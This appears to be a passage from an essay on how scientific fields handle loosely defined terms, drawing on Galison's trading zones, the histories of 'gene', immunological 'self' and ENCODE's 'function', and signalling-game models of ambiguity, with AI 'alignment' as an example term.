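Groups in regular contact often develop a language for communicating with each other. It may begin as a jargon, a handful of shared terms, and grow into a pidgin, a simplified language built from at least two others that is nobody's mother tongue. It becomes a creole if people extend it until children can grow up speaking it. Galison thinks scientific groups do the same, and he counts diagrams, computer programs and rules of calculation as parts of these languages. He thinks biochemistry has become a creole. "Neutronics", which nuclear scientists and engineers hoped to establish after 1945, more or less died out.

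Peter Galison used the term "mass" to test Kuhn's view directly. Kuhn had written that scientists could measure Newtonian and Einsteinian mass in the same way only at low speeds, and that even then the two were different concepts. In the early 1900s, several theorists disagreed about the mass of the electron. Max Abraham took the electron to be a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the source of the mass but thought the electron flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop it from flying apart. Einstein set aside the attempt to derive mass from electromagnetism and started from what clocks and rulers measure.

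Two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, sent very fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields to measure their mass at right angles to their motion. All four theorists accepted that the results bore on their theories. Lorentz conceded that Kaufmann's figures contradicted his hypothesis and wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but analysed the data in detail and designed his own version. Galison searched published and unpublished papers for signs that these men were switching into one another's theories to relate the results to their own, and found none.

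That is strong evidence against the view that people with different concepts of mass must talk past each other. It is weaker evidence against Kuhn's later position, that rivals can compare theories using the words they still share, because all of them presumably meant the same thing by "The beam landed here on the plate."

A 1960s textbook on quantum theory by James Bjorken and Sidney Drell shows how physicists simplify a language for outsiders. It has one volume for experimenters and another for theorists. The experimenters' volume leaves out most of the proofs and gives rules for drawing a diagram and turning it into a number. In that volume the symbol ψ stands for the wave function of a single particle, while in the theorists' volume it stands for an operator at each point of space and time, which can create and destroy particles. Both groups of readers can still agree on how to calculate,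 for example, the way an electron deflects light.

### Radar and equivalent circuits

In late 1940 physicists and engineers set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build radar around a British device that produced microwaves. They organised the laboratory like a radar set, with a separate space for each main part of the set, and put engineers and physicists at neighbouring desks. In the space for the display, a man who had recorded sound for a film studio worked alongside a physicist from Yale. One experimental physicist wrote at the time that people had to work together in person, because seminars were too shallow and written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread".

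The engineers' usual methods did not work on microwaves. Ordinary circuit theory treats a resistor or a length of wire as a unit with fixed properties. But a microwave's wavelength is about as long as these components, so they radiate its energy away. The laboratory therefore sent its microwaves through hollow metal pipes and cavities, to which the old formulas did not apply.

The theorists could use Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism, to calculate the electromagnetic field inside a pipe. But every bend and junction posed a new and difficult mathematical problem, and an engineer designing a radar set couldn't stop to solve each one.

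Julian Schwinger's group of theorists had to produce rules that engineers could use. At first Schwinger worked as a physicist would, relating the waves that enter a junction to the waves that leave it. As the war went on, he took up an old engineering technique, the equivalent circuit. When engineers analysed a loudspeaker, for example, they replaced its complicated mechanics on paper with an imaginary circuit of ordinary electrical parts that gave the same output for the same input.

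Schwinger did the same for microwave pipes. The theorists solved the hard field problem for a given junction and expressed the answer as the values of a few hypothetical circuit components. The engineers could then put those components into a larger network and calculate its behaviour with ordinary algebra, without going back to Maxwell's equations.

Galison insists that this was not translation, because the shared scheme was new to both engineers and theorists and thinner than what either group believed. The engineers couldn't carry over the familiar meanings of voltage, current and resistance, which have no simple counterparts in a microwave pipe, and the theorists had dropped most of what they knew about the field. After the war, universities taught the scheme in courses, and the pidgin had become a creole by the time students could train in microwave electronics without first becoming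 field theorists or radio engineers.

It also changed the physicists' own work. Calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, gave infinite answers. Schwinger later said he had learned from his radar work to set aside the inner details that an experiment does not probe. In his version of renormalisation, the method that made the answers finite, he summarised the unneeded details of high-energy processes in a few parameters, much as he had done with the pipes.

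No one can say how much the shared scheme contributed to radar compared with the nearly $3 billion spent on it or the fear of losing the war. But this evidence is better than a general report that people with different outlooks got along, because it includes specific calculations that the engineers could do only with equivalent circuits. As with Lichtenberg's symbols, the rules for using the circuits were strict, and the groups were free to differ only about the underlying physics.

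### Four kinds of trading zone, and people who speak both languages

People now use "trading zone" for almost any collaboration between disciplines. In 2007 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Michael Gorman, tried to distinguish kinds of trading zone by whether the groups cooperate freely or one coerces the other, and whether they end up with one culture or remain distinct.

Groups that cooperate and merge form an inter-language zone, as biologists and chemists did in creating biochemistry. Where one group coerces another and they stay distinct, they form an enforced zone, as on a Roman galley, where slaves learned just enough of their masters' language to row. In a subversive zone, one group's language displaces the others until everybody uses it, as happened with Microsoft Windows. Groups that cooperate but stay distinct form a fractionated zone. They may cooperate through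 boundary objects or through people who have learned to speak another group's language.

Galison's account centres on the inter-language zone. The subversive zone may matter just as much for a young field, because the field could settle on one group's meaning of a word this way without anyone having argued for it. A historian who saw only that usage had converged could mistake this for agreement. The radar work doesn't fit a single kind of zone. Galison notes that the physicists had more prestige and controlled the programme, and he suspects that they supplied most of the terms while the engineers supplied the ways of calculating.

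Interactional expertise is the ability to speak a specialty's language without practising the specialty. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the term to Collins's years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He did no physics, but by the late 1990s he was joining in their technical arguments. In 2000 he told the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long, that a 40-metre prototype had not taught the physicists enough about noise to justify building the full-sized machines. The director answered that the prototype could already measure movements as small as LIGO required, and that doing the same over a longer distance was an engineering problem.

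Collins and Evans go further and propose that a person who has only talked with specialists could, in principle, become indistinguishable from them in any purely verbal test. They test such claims with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and someone posing as one. *Expertise Revisited I* mentions a trial in which Collins posed as a gravitational-wave physicist. According to a report by Jim Giles in *Nature* (2006), seven of nine physicists who read the answers could not tell which were his, and the other two picked him as the physicist.

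Nine judges are few, and passing for a physicist is different from being right about physics. Collins also tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis, an attempt the paper calls futile and perhaps misguided. The general claim is also hard to test, because somebody who fails may not have talked enough with specialists, and somebody who passes may have picked up some practice. Collins and Evans now think the claim needs modifying for people born with certain conditions that affect early brain development.

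Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, complain that Collins stretched the category of interactional expertise until it put activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. They also think he misunderstands the body's role in expertise. Collins and Evans similarly warn against other people's "lite" version of their term, which entitles anyone to join a technical debate. They say that authors use "trading zone" and "boundary object" in the same way, as if the name explained how the cooperation worked.

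Not everyone in a field needs this skill. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes an "ambassadorial model", in which a group sends one or a few members to spend time with another group and learn its language, then relies on them to represent that group's thinking at home. Gravitational-wave physicists needed ambassadors because they wanted astronomers to point telescopes at the source of a possible signal, and had to know what the astronomers would find useful. Ambassadors are also the most likely to notice a hidden disagreement, since they have heard both groups use the same word.

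### How far the analogy goes

One criticism of the comparison with trading peoples is that scientists understand each other largely because their education has given them common habits, so the pidgin explains less of that understanding than it seems to. Trading groups that share a history, material culture and practices are unlikely to differ very deeply, and groups that share none of these are a poor model for physicists, who have attended similar lectures and know the same mathematics.

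The radar case is open to this objection. The theorists and engineers could all do algebra, most of them presumably spoke English, and they all wanted to detect aircraft. Galison can reply that this common background existed before the war and had not been enough, since engineers still had no usable way to calculate with microwaves. But that reply makes the background a necessary part of the explanation, and a young field that recruits from philosophy, computer science and policy may have much less of it.

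Nordmann adds that scientists keep trying to overcome their differences because they share an idea of what science should eventually deliver. He also relays a request from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina for samples of what people in trading zones wrote or said, to show how stable and distinct these pidgins are. Galison argues in his defence that symbols and procedures can count as languages, but this does not answer her request.

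Some evidence comes from groups with less in common. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's study of disputes over water in California and Florida. Early meetings about the Everglades "exploded", and regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests never agreed on what the wetlands were for. They still negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water. Galison says that nobody yet understands why some disputes move forward this way and others don't.

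### What separates a pidgin from confusion

In both a pidgin and a muddle, people use one word for different things. The two differ partly in whether people know they are doing this. The engineers at the Radiation Laboratory knew that the components in an equivalent circuit were not really inside the pipe. Lorentz remarked that Einstein "simply postulates what we have deduced", so he could see where their theories differed. Lichtenberg told a friend that he wrote like a follower of Franklin whenever the number of electrical fluids was not the subject, but that this did not mean he endorsed Franklin's theory. All of them knew that the shared meaning was local and didn't expect it to hold outside the work they used it for.

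The exchanges could also fail in ways that both sides would notice. Galison's account of mathematicians and string theorists around 1990 gives the clearest example. The mathematicians had long been counting the curves that fit in a certain geometric space, and had found 2,875 of the simplest type and 609,250 of the next. Two Norwegian mathematicians then used a computer to count the third type and got 2,682,549,425. Physicists working from a theory of how strings collide got 317,206,375.

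Neither group could follow the other's methods, and they shared almost no vocabulary. But they knew that the two numbers could not both be right. Soon the Norwegians found an error in their program, and the corrected count matched the physicists' figure. The mathematicians now had a reason to learn what the physicists were doing, and within a few years the two groups were writing papers together and discussing how to train students in both subjects.

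If the two groups had shared only a word, each could have kept using it in its own way and taken the other's results as support. The same can happen when two researchers both approve a model as "aligned", but one has checked that it follows instructions and the other cares whether it would try to seize control. They can give the word a local meaning by saying which of these they tested. To find out that they disagree, they also need a case in which the model passes one test and fails the other.

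## Histories of loosely defined terms in other sciences

Biologists and social scientists have often had to work with words that lack the strict rules that came with the physicists' shared symbols. The results range from a century of productive research on the gene to a public quarrel over what it means for DNA to have a function.

### The immunological "self"

During the Second World War, researchers studying skin grafts on badly burned patients found that the body destroyed the new skin unless it came from the patient or the patient's twin. The immunologist Macfarlane Burnet built a theory on this finding. In 1949 he and Frank Fenner proposed that, before birth, the body gets rid of the immune cells that would react to its own tissues, so that the "self" was whatever the remaining cells ignored. By the late 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion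 of Self and Non-self*, immunologists were calling their subject the science of telling self from non-self.

Immunology included clinicians, chemists and biologists with competing research programmes and different ideas of the self. Chemists who studied antibodies could focus on the molecules and assume there was a self to defend. Burnet wanted to explain how the self comes about. An older tradition, dating to Elie Metchnikoff in the 1880s, held that immune cells keep re-establishing an organism's identity as they repair tissue and clear away old cells, so there is never a finished self for them to protect. In 1974 Niels Jerne described the immune system without referring to a self, as a network that responds only to disturbances of its own balance.

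By 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger could list about half a dozen definitions of the self. One covered everything the organism's genome encodes, another everything under the skin, and another the body's proteins above a certain concentration. They are not interchangeable. For example, a fetus is under its mother's skin but gets half its genes from its father, so it can be part of her self under the second definition but not entirely under the first.

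In *The Strength of Loose Concepts* (1992), the historian Ilana Löwy uses the case of immunology to connect "boundary concepts" with the growth of a discipline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* cites her for the point that a concept can be fairly well defined in each setting where researchers use it and still be vague at the boundaries between fields. This resembles Star's account of groups that move between a loose shared version and their own strict ones. In immunology, it would mean that a chemist and a transplant surgeon could each have a workable idea of the self, while the vague shared idea let them treat their results as findings about one subject.

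It is less clear how much the word "self" helped immunologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the concept with integrating a diverse discipline, but also describes the discipline as split into communities "barely conversant with each other". If those communities barely talked, the word may have given immunologists a shared identity without leading to much joint work.

Fagan (2023) argues in *Immunology and Population Health* that immunologists can also collaborate without sharing concepts at all. An immunologist who has worked out an immune mechanism in mice picks out one molecule in it that may do the same job in people. She then needs enough patients in whom that molecule is altered, and clinicians can help her find them and collect the data. They can discuss the molecule and the patients without mentioning the self. American drug regulators encourage this arrangement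 by requiring laboratory evidence of how a new drug is supposed to work before they allow clinical trials. Fagan credits exchanges between immunologists and epidemiologists with helping to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

Fagan mainly explains how immunologists work with outsiders, whereas Löwy wrote about the growth of immunology itself, so both could be right. Fagan relies on practitioners' remarks and a description of common practice, and does not count how many collaborations follow this path. But her account offers another explanation for the successes of a field with a famously loose central term. The common aim of treating patients may have contributed to successes that one would otherwise credit to the term.

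The history of autoimmunity shows how hard it is to blame a loose term for a mistake. Burnet expected healthy adults to have no immune cells that react to the body's own tissues, and he compared such cells to a cancer. Researchers later found many of them in healthy people. Burnet's view was wrong but clear enough to test, so his error doesn't count against loose terms.

The later use of "autoimmunity" is better evidence of confusion. The word came to cover both the immune system's routine maintenance of the body and diseases in which it attacks the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends keeping the word for the diseases and calling the maintenance "concinnity". It also suggests that the idea of a self under attack has led researchers to focus on full-blown immune reactions, and that immunologists know little about what the system does at rest. That focus comes from the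 connotations of "self", and a precise definition of the word might not have prevented it.

Immunologists have since proposed theories that do without Burnet's distinction between self and non-self. Charles Janeway argued that the immune system responds to molecular patterns typical of microbes. Matzinger argued that it responds to signals from damaged or stressed tissue, and Thomas Pradeu and Edgardo Carosella that it responds to abrupt changes in the molecules it meets. These theories differ in their predictions. A simple self/non-self theory predicts that the body will reject a foreign substance that does no damage, while Matzinger's predicts that the body will leave it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016) reports that many immunologists still find the concept of self a powerful aid to thinking, and that some defend it as a correct description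 of how the immune system is organised.

### "Gene"

Wilhelm Johannsen, a Danish botanist, coined "gene" in 1909 because he wanted a word for the unit of heredity that didn't commit him to any theory of it. He shortened an existing term, "pangene", and meant only that "something" in the reproductive cells helps to determine a property of the organism. The word was loose in a different way from "self", because it began with one meaning that specified very little and acquired several meanings later.

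Geneticists could leave open what a gene was made of because their breeding experiments did not depend on it. From 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan crossed fruit flies with unusual traits. If two traits depended on separate genes that flies inherited at random, offspring should receive both together about half the time. If they depended on one gene, offspring should always receive both together. Morgan found pairs of traits that offspring received together at rates between these two. He inferred that some genes lie along the same line, that matching lines can exchange sections, and that two genes are close together if an exchange rarely separates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he and his students used these frequencies to map the fruit fly's genes, although nobody yet knew what a gene consisted of. A geneticist who doubted that genes were separate particles could still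 repeat the crosses and get the same frequencies.

Over the next decades, researchers gave the word "gene" more definite meanings. Population geneticists used it for an abstract unit in their calculations, and Morgan's school used it for a piece of a chromosome. George Beadle and Edward Tatum found mutant bread moulds that could not carry out particular metabolic steps, which supported the view that each gene helps produce one enzyme.

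In 1957 Seymour Benzer, who had mapped mutations inside the genes of a virus, concluded that biologists needed to revise the idea of the gene as a single unit of mutation, recombination and function. He proposed three new words, "muton", "recon" and "cistron", but only "cistron" caught on to any extent. In the 1970s researchers discovered that the cells of animals and plants cut segments out of the RNA copy of a gene before using it to make a protein. The cells can join the remaining segments in different ways, so one stretch of DNA can produce several proteins. Walter Gilbert named the regions that cells remove "introns" and the regions they keep "exons". Biologists widely adopted both of these precise terms and kept using the loosely defined term "gene".

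Biologists could define "gene" strictly for a particular job. The Human Genome Project counted stretches of DNA with a start and a stop signal for making a protein, and found only about 23,000 in the human genome. This surprised researchers because apparently simpler organisms had as many genes or more. The count depends on that definition of a gene, which excludes DNA that regulates other genes and RNA that cells use without turning it into protein. Still, two laboratories using the definition could compare their counts without agreeing on what a gene really is.

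Several historians consider this looseness a strength. Rheinberger (2000), in *Gene Concepts*, argues for an "epistemology of the imprecise" and presents the gene as a boundary object. Rheinberger and Müller-Wille write in *The Gene* that biologists have never had a stable definition of the gene that all of them accepted. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Lenny Moss, who called the gene "the central organizing theme of twentieth century biology", and also refers readers to Evelyn Fox Keller's history.

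These accounts are good evidence that a science can flourish for a century without an agreed definition of its main term. They are weaker evidence that it flourished because it lacked one, since geneticists also had excellent experiments and, later, a lot of money. The philosopher Ingo Brigandt offers a more specific defence, arguing that changing a term's meaning can be rational if researchers still use the term for the same aim. They can then judge a new meaning by whether it serves that aim better than the old one.

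Genetics meets Brigandt's condition, although its focus changed. After biologists accepted that genes consist of DNA, they turned from asking what genes are to asking how cells use them to make proteins. Hermann Muller had already written in 1922 that a theory of the gene had to explain both how genes copy themselves and how they bring about other chemical products. The structure of DNA, published in 1953, suggested an answer to the first question, and work on proteins later answered much of the second. Biologists could recognise both as answers because the questions were older than the new meaning of "gene". The condition does require someone to have stated the aim separately from the word, as Muller did. If a field's only statement of its aim uses the loose term, a change in the term's meaning may change the aim without anyone noticing.

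The word "gene" caused some trouble. Breeding experiments justified claims about differences, such as that flies with different versions of a gene have differently coloured eyes. They did not show that the gene contains the eye colour or produces it alone, since many genes affect each character and most genes affect several. Many embryologists nonetheless thought geneticists were claiming that the fertilised egg already determines the organism's parts, whereas they themselves believed the parts form through interactions between the nucleus, the rest of the cell and the environment. Flodin (2017) found that the word's meaning still shifts in recent genetics research articles.

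Some philosophers have seen a deeper break between the older and molecular concepts of the gene. Michael Ruse argued that the two are incompatible, partly because the older gene was a unit of mutation and recombination as well as function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Kuhn's picture of revolutions fits genetics poorly. Much of the vocabulary and many of the practices survived the changes in theory, and geneticists themselves don't appear to have experienced a sharp break.

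### "Function" in the ENCODE project

The ENCODE project was launched in 2003 to identify every functional element in the human genome. Its researchers looked for DNA that cells copy into RNA, including RNA that is never translated into protein, and for places where proteins attach to DNA or chemical modifications occur. In 2012 they announced that about 80 per cent of the genome has biochemical function, which they took to refute the idea that most of it is "junk".

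Most of the genome could lack a function in the evolutionary sense that ENCODE's critics had in mind, even if ENCODE's figure was right. A cell might copy a stretch of DNA into RNA and then break the RNA down. If this had no effect on the organism, selection would not preserve the sequence.

Three claims were involved. The weakest is that something happens at a piece of DNA, which is what ENCODE measured. A stronger claim is that this activity contributes to something the organism can do, which biologists can test by removing the DNA and checking whether the organism loses that ability. The critics' claim is about the sequence's evolutionary history and requires evidence that selection has acted on it. Evidence for the first claim is a reason to investigate the other two, but doesn't establish either.

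Sterner notes that biologists often avoid confusion by writing "biochemical function" or "evolutionary function". ENCODE's 80 per cent figure was described as biochemical, so a careful reader could have understood it correctly. But the researchers went on to reject "junk DNA". People who call DNA junk usually mean that it does nothing useful for the organism, and showing that it is chemically active doesn't refute them. Sterner cites a 2014 paper by Germain and colleagues on another part of the controversy, whether ENCODE's presentation had used "function" and "junk" in a way that exaggerated the project's achievements.

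Distinguishing the senses of "functional" made this dispute smaller and easier to investigate, but did not end it. The 80 per cent figure no longer contradicts the view that selection shaped only a small part of the genome. People can still disagree about how much of the active DNA matters to the organism, a question more experiments could help answer. They can also disagree about whether the researchers oversold their results, or about which sense geneticists should mean when they write "functional" without qualification.

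### "Organizational effectiveness"

Social scientists used "organizational effectiveness" to mean how well an organisation does what it should, a definition that leaves open what it should do and for whom. Paul Hirsch and Daniel Levin traced several decades of the term's use and in 1999 described a life cycle for broad "umbrella" terms such as this. In Sterner's summary, researchers are enthusiastic about a term at first, then criticise its ambiguity at length, and finally clarify or abandon it.

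Critics had good reason to complain about the 19 measures of effectiveness in use in the 1970s. Suppose that one study measures a firm's effectiveness by output per worker and finds that strict supervision increases it, while another measures it by how many employees stay and finds that strict supervision reduces it. The papers' titles would contradict each other even though their findings were compatible. A reviewer who averaged the two results would get a number that described neither output nor staff turnover.

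Loosely defined terms can also be useful inside an organisation. Sterner cites Altomonte's 2020 study of health-care staff who had to prepare patients to look after themselves after discharge and also bring in as much insurance money as possible. They reconciled these duties partly by keeping different interpretations of the phrase "independent aging". A definition that favoured one duty might have set staff who had to work together against each other. A researcher comparing several hospitals, however, needs to know which patients count as independent.

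The life cycle is less useful for forecasting. Almost any criticised term will fit it if both clarification and abandonment count as the last stage, and Sterner's summary provides no way to tell early on which to expect. Abandoning a term is not always a failure either. Researchers who stop asking what makes organisations effective, and instead ask what reduces staff turnover, may have found a better question.

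The histories of "self" and "gene" also suggest an outcome that the cycle leaves out, in which researchers neither settle on one meaning nor drop the word. Immunologists have criticised "self" since at least the 1990s, and many commentators have asked whether biology still needs "gene". Researchers have kept both words for teaching, for talking across specialties and for describing their field to outsiders, but use stricter terms where a result depends on them.

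### What made the difference

The geneticists' clearest advantage was that they could run experiments whose results did not depend on anyone's definition. Morgan's flies inherited two characters together at a certain rate whatever he took a gene to be. Transplant researchers had a similar advantage, since they could see whether a graft survived. Researchers who studied effectiveness had no shared test, because choosing a measure already meant deciding what effectiveness was. A loose term seems much safer when researchers can point to the same result and then argue about what it means.

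ENCODE's conclusion about junk DNA used measurements of "function" in the biochemical sense to support a claim that required the evolutionary sense. Critics could accept the findings about where proteins attached to DNA and still reject the conclusion. Both senses were reasonably clear to the people who used them, so the case shows that shared experiments and strict definitions within each group are not enough to prevent this kind of mismatch.

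ENCODE also unsettled the meaning of "gene", another loosely defined term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the project's researchers found RNA copies that overlap, products assembled from widely separated pieces of DNA, and regulatory sequences scattered far from the genes they control. Exceptions to the classic picture of a gene began to seem typical. Yet the public dispute was about "function", probably because the project's most striking claim depended on how readers understood that word. If "functional" meant "chemically active", ENCODE had catalogued a great deal of activity, but if it meant "useful to the organism", ENCODE had overturned a well-known view of the genome. No comparable claim depended on the definition of "gene".

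High stakes make a loose word more dangerous because people can benefit from choosing the reading that favours them. High stakes also lead others to check how the word is used. The critics of ENCODE noticed the shift in meaning because they cared whether the genome was mostly junk. A similar shift in a paper that nobody had reason to contest could have gone unnoticed for years, so loose terms may do the most harm in claims that many people care about slightly but nobody cares about enough to check.

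The kind of looseness probably matters too. Johannsen's "gene" was a placeholder, and experiments could fill in what it left out. "Function" already had rival senses that researchers used for different purposes, and no experiment on DNA could show which was right. Researchers who want to leave a term open therefore have some reason to follow Johannsen and say what they don't yet know before several groups settle on different meanings.

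### What four cases cannot show

These explanations come from people who already knew how each field had turned out. If research on organisations had flourished, the 19 measures might now look like a healthy variety of approaches. Historians might likewise blame Johannsen for giving biologists such a loosely defined word if genetics had stalled in the 1920s.

Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of shared experiments, strict local definitions and high stakes. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them. Genetics had both shared experiments and strict local definitions for most of its history, so it can't show how well either would have worked alone.

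The four terms are also not a fair sample of loose terms. Historians write about "gene" because genetics mattered. The sample omits words that a few laboratories shared for a decade and then dropped, as well as fields that fixed their definitions early, whether they did well or badly. Precise terms can fail too, as Benzer's "muton" and "recon" did, although their failure seems to have hindered biologists very little.

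A better test would start with terms whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A researcher could list the words that several groups have recently started to share, record how each group defines them and which published claims depend on a particular definition, and predict which words will cause trouble. Checking the predictions would take about twenty years, which may be why historians have preferred to study terms whose outcomes are already known.

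## Models of when ambiguity pays and whom it pays

Modellers can vary how much effort a precise word takes, or how much a reader already knows, and see when a loose word does better. They usually call a signal ambiguous if it can stand for more than one thing, which includes polysemy but is much broader. Several have found conditions under which ambiguity helps, but a young research field may not meet them.

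### What context does to a word with several senses

In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argued that any efficient way of communicating will be ambiguous if the context tells people something about what the speaker means, because words that repeat what the listener already knows waste effort. The linguist Noam Chomsky, by contrast, has cited ambiguity as a sign that language is poorly designed for preventing misunderstanding.

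They measured a listener's uncertainty with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible meaning, and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is 0 bits when the listener is certain of the meaning and 1 bit when the listener is choosing between two equally likely meanings.

Suppose researchers use "aligned" in three senses: following instructions, avoiding social harm and not seeking control. Without context, a reader gives these senses probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If two people pick a sense independently with these probabilities, they agree with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, so they differ 62.5 per cent of the time.

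Suppose the word appears in a paper about following instructions, which shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy falls to about 0.57 bits, and the two people differ 18.5 per cent of the time. A reader who always picks the most likely sense is wrong 10 per cent of the time instead of 50.

Context has removed 0.93 bits of uncertainty, so the writer needs to supply only the remaining 0.57. Piantadosi and colleagues prove that an informative context always lowers the entropy on average. A word can therefore look very ambiguous in a dictionary but cause little trouble in use. However, an efficient speaker leaves out whatever the context provides, so anyone who later encounters the words without that context cannot recover the missing information.

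Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that ambiguity saves effort. Pilots say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B" because the longer names are harder to confuse over a bad radio link, but they take longer to say. When the context already separates two meanings, as it does for a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights, people can use one short, easy word for both. They found support for this argument in large collections of English, German and Dutch words.

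These benefits go to people who know the context. Suppose the field has three groups, each of which uses its own favourite sense of a term 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two senses 5 per cent. If the first group writes a little over half the papers and the other two split the rest equally, the field as a whole uses the senses in the original proportions. A newcomer who knows those proportions but can't tell which group wrote a paper will, on average, differ from the writer on the term's sense 62.5 per cent of the time. The writer's colleagues will differ from him only 18.5 per cent of the time.

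A reader from another group does even worse. If she reads the first group's paper with her own group's habits, her reading differs from the writer's meaning about 91 per cent of the time. Entropy measures only how uncertain she is, and hers is still 0.57 bits, the same as an insider's, so she has no more reason than an insider to ask what the writer meant.

Piantadosi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that speakers and listeners have very similar expectations about language and the world, and the same ability to use context. They mention work by Juba and others in which ambiguity helps even when those expectations differ to a limited degree. They also assume, as an approximation, that miscommunication is rare enough to ignore. Their evidence is mostly about ordinary language, and they acknowledge that researchers who collected real cases of harmful ambiguity could not estimate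 how often such cases occur.

Piantadosi and colleagues describe an experiment in which speakers tended to say "small bat" if a larger bat was also present, but were much less likely to say "baseball bat" if the other bat was an animal. They infer that this sort of ambiguity rarely causes enough trouble to be worth avoiding. Another possible explanation is that speakers with one sense of a word in mind don't notice the other. That would be less reassuring, because researchers who miss a second sense when writing a paper have no listener there to correct them.

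### Signalling games with a price for precision

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which chance picks a state of the world, such as rain or sun. One player, the sender, sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, such as taking an umbrella. Both players get a payoff only if the act suits the state. If sending signals doesn't reduce the payoffs and there are at least as many signals as states, the players do best with a separate signal for each state.

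Santana (2014), in *Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling*, changed the game so that more complex signalling strategies carried a larger penalty and the receiver could combine the signal with independent information about the state. Evolution then favoured ambiguous signals.

A much simpler version shows why. Suppose a correct act is worth 1 and a precise strategy carries a penalty of 0.15 relative to an ambiguous one. The precise strategy always produces the correct act, so it earns 0.85. The ambiguous strategy earns 0.90 if the receiver guesses right from context nine times out of ten, so it does better despite causing more mistakes. It does worse if she guesses wrong more than 15 per cent of the time. Ambiguity is better whenever the expected loss from misreadings is smaller than the penalty for precision.

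The same arithmetic gives rough numbers for Sterner's warning about growing communities. In the example with three senses, readers who know the context and pick the most likely sense are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and newcomers who don't know it are wrong 50 per cent of the time. If the penalty for using a precise term is 0.15, the ambiguous word becomes the worse choice once newcomers make up more than one in eight readers, though the exact share depends on invented numbers.

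Santana's result depends on both changes to the game. In *Judges' Queries and Presenter's Replies* (2013), an online discussion of a poster about the model, he said that precise signallers always displaced ambiguous ones when he removed the contextual information. Citing figures from memory, he added that in simulations that began with random populations, ambiguous signallers had very little advantage at a cost of 0.01, while at about 0.1 almost no population moved towards perfect precision. When a judge took him to be claiming that less informative signals improve coordination, he replied that they risk making it worse, but that the players can still benefit overall.

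*The evolution of ambiguity in sender–receiver signaling games* reports that ambiguous strategies can transfer information perfectly when there are contextual cues, and that in simulations such strategies are as likely to emerge as precise ones. This suggests that ambiguity is harmless when the context is good enough, but is better than precision only if it also saves something.

*Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes* (O'Connor 2015) shows that the receiver doesn't always need context for ambiguity to help. In its game, similar states lie close together, and an act that is perfect for one state is nearly right for its neighbours. Vervet monkeys, for example, use the same alarm call for a hawk whether it is near or far, and diving into the nearest bush is a decent response even if it may not be the best one. The sender decides how many signals to have, and each additional signal lowers both players'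 payoffs.

O'Connor gives an example with 100 states in a line and 100 matching acts. The payoff is 100 minus the distance between the state and the chosen act, minus the cost of the signals. With n signals, the players do best if they divide the line into n equal stretches and the receiver chooses the act in the middle of the stretch she hears about. She is then off by about 25/n on average. If each signal costs a, the average payoff is roughly

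100 − 25/n − na

This game has a best amount of looseness, and going beyond it makes both players worse off. If each signal carries a penalty of 1, a fifth signal is worth adding because it reduces the average error from about 6.25 to 5. A sixth reduces it by only about 0.8, so the players should stop at five. If the penalty is 5 per signal, they should stop at two. In a game with 1,000 states and a penalty of 1 per signal, the best number is 16, and each signal covers about 60 states.

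The kind of looseness matters as well. O'Connor points out that people call both a rattlesnake and a scheming colleague "dangerous", but it would be a mistake to treat them the same way. A listener needs context to know which one the speaker means, so Santana's model fits this word better than hers. "Reliable" resembles the hawk call if it covers models that follow instructions 95 per cent and 99 per cent of the time, because similar precautions suit both. "Aligned" is more like "dangerous", because knowing that a model follows instructions is little help in judging whether it would resist shutdown, and no intermediate precaution suits both meanings.

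Even rational people who want the same thing would sometimes misread each other. In *Pragmatic Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication*, Suzuki (2021) modeled speakers for whom longer descriptions take more effort. When people communicate on varied occasions and their perceptions meet a further condition, Suzuki found that even the slightest extra effort leads to some miscommunication in every reasonably efficient equilibrium. Occasional misreadings are therefore not enough to show that a field has chosen its words badly.

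### People who start with different codes

Piantadosi and colleagues assumed that both sides attach much the same meanings to words. Koçak, Park and Puranam (2021) dropped that assumption in *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI communication*. Using computational models, they found that ambiguity can compensate when two communicators attach different meanings to their signals. They suggest that a machine should start with a moderately ambiguous code when communicating with a new user, and call this the "adaptive ambiguity" hypothesis.

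For example, a speaker might use "robust" for models that cope with unfamiliar data, while a listener uses it for models that withstand deliberate attacks. If the listener is certain of her own sense, she misreads him every time and has no successes to learn from. If she gives his sense a 30 per cent chance, she understands him three times in ten and can shift towards his sense whenever the conversation goes well. However, 30 per cent of the time she now misreads speakers who share her original sense.

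The listener benefits because she is unsure what "robust" means and keeps both possibilities open. If half the researchers in a field are certain of one sense and half are certain of the other, the word has two meanings, but no individual researcher has an ambiguous code. The model therefore supports holding one's own definitions loosely. It gives much weaker support to a term that looks loose only when someone compares how different groups use it.

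### When the speaker wants something else

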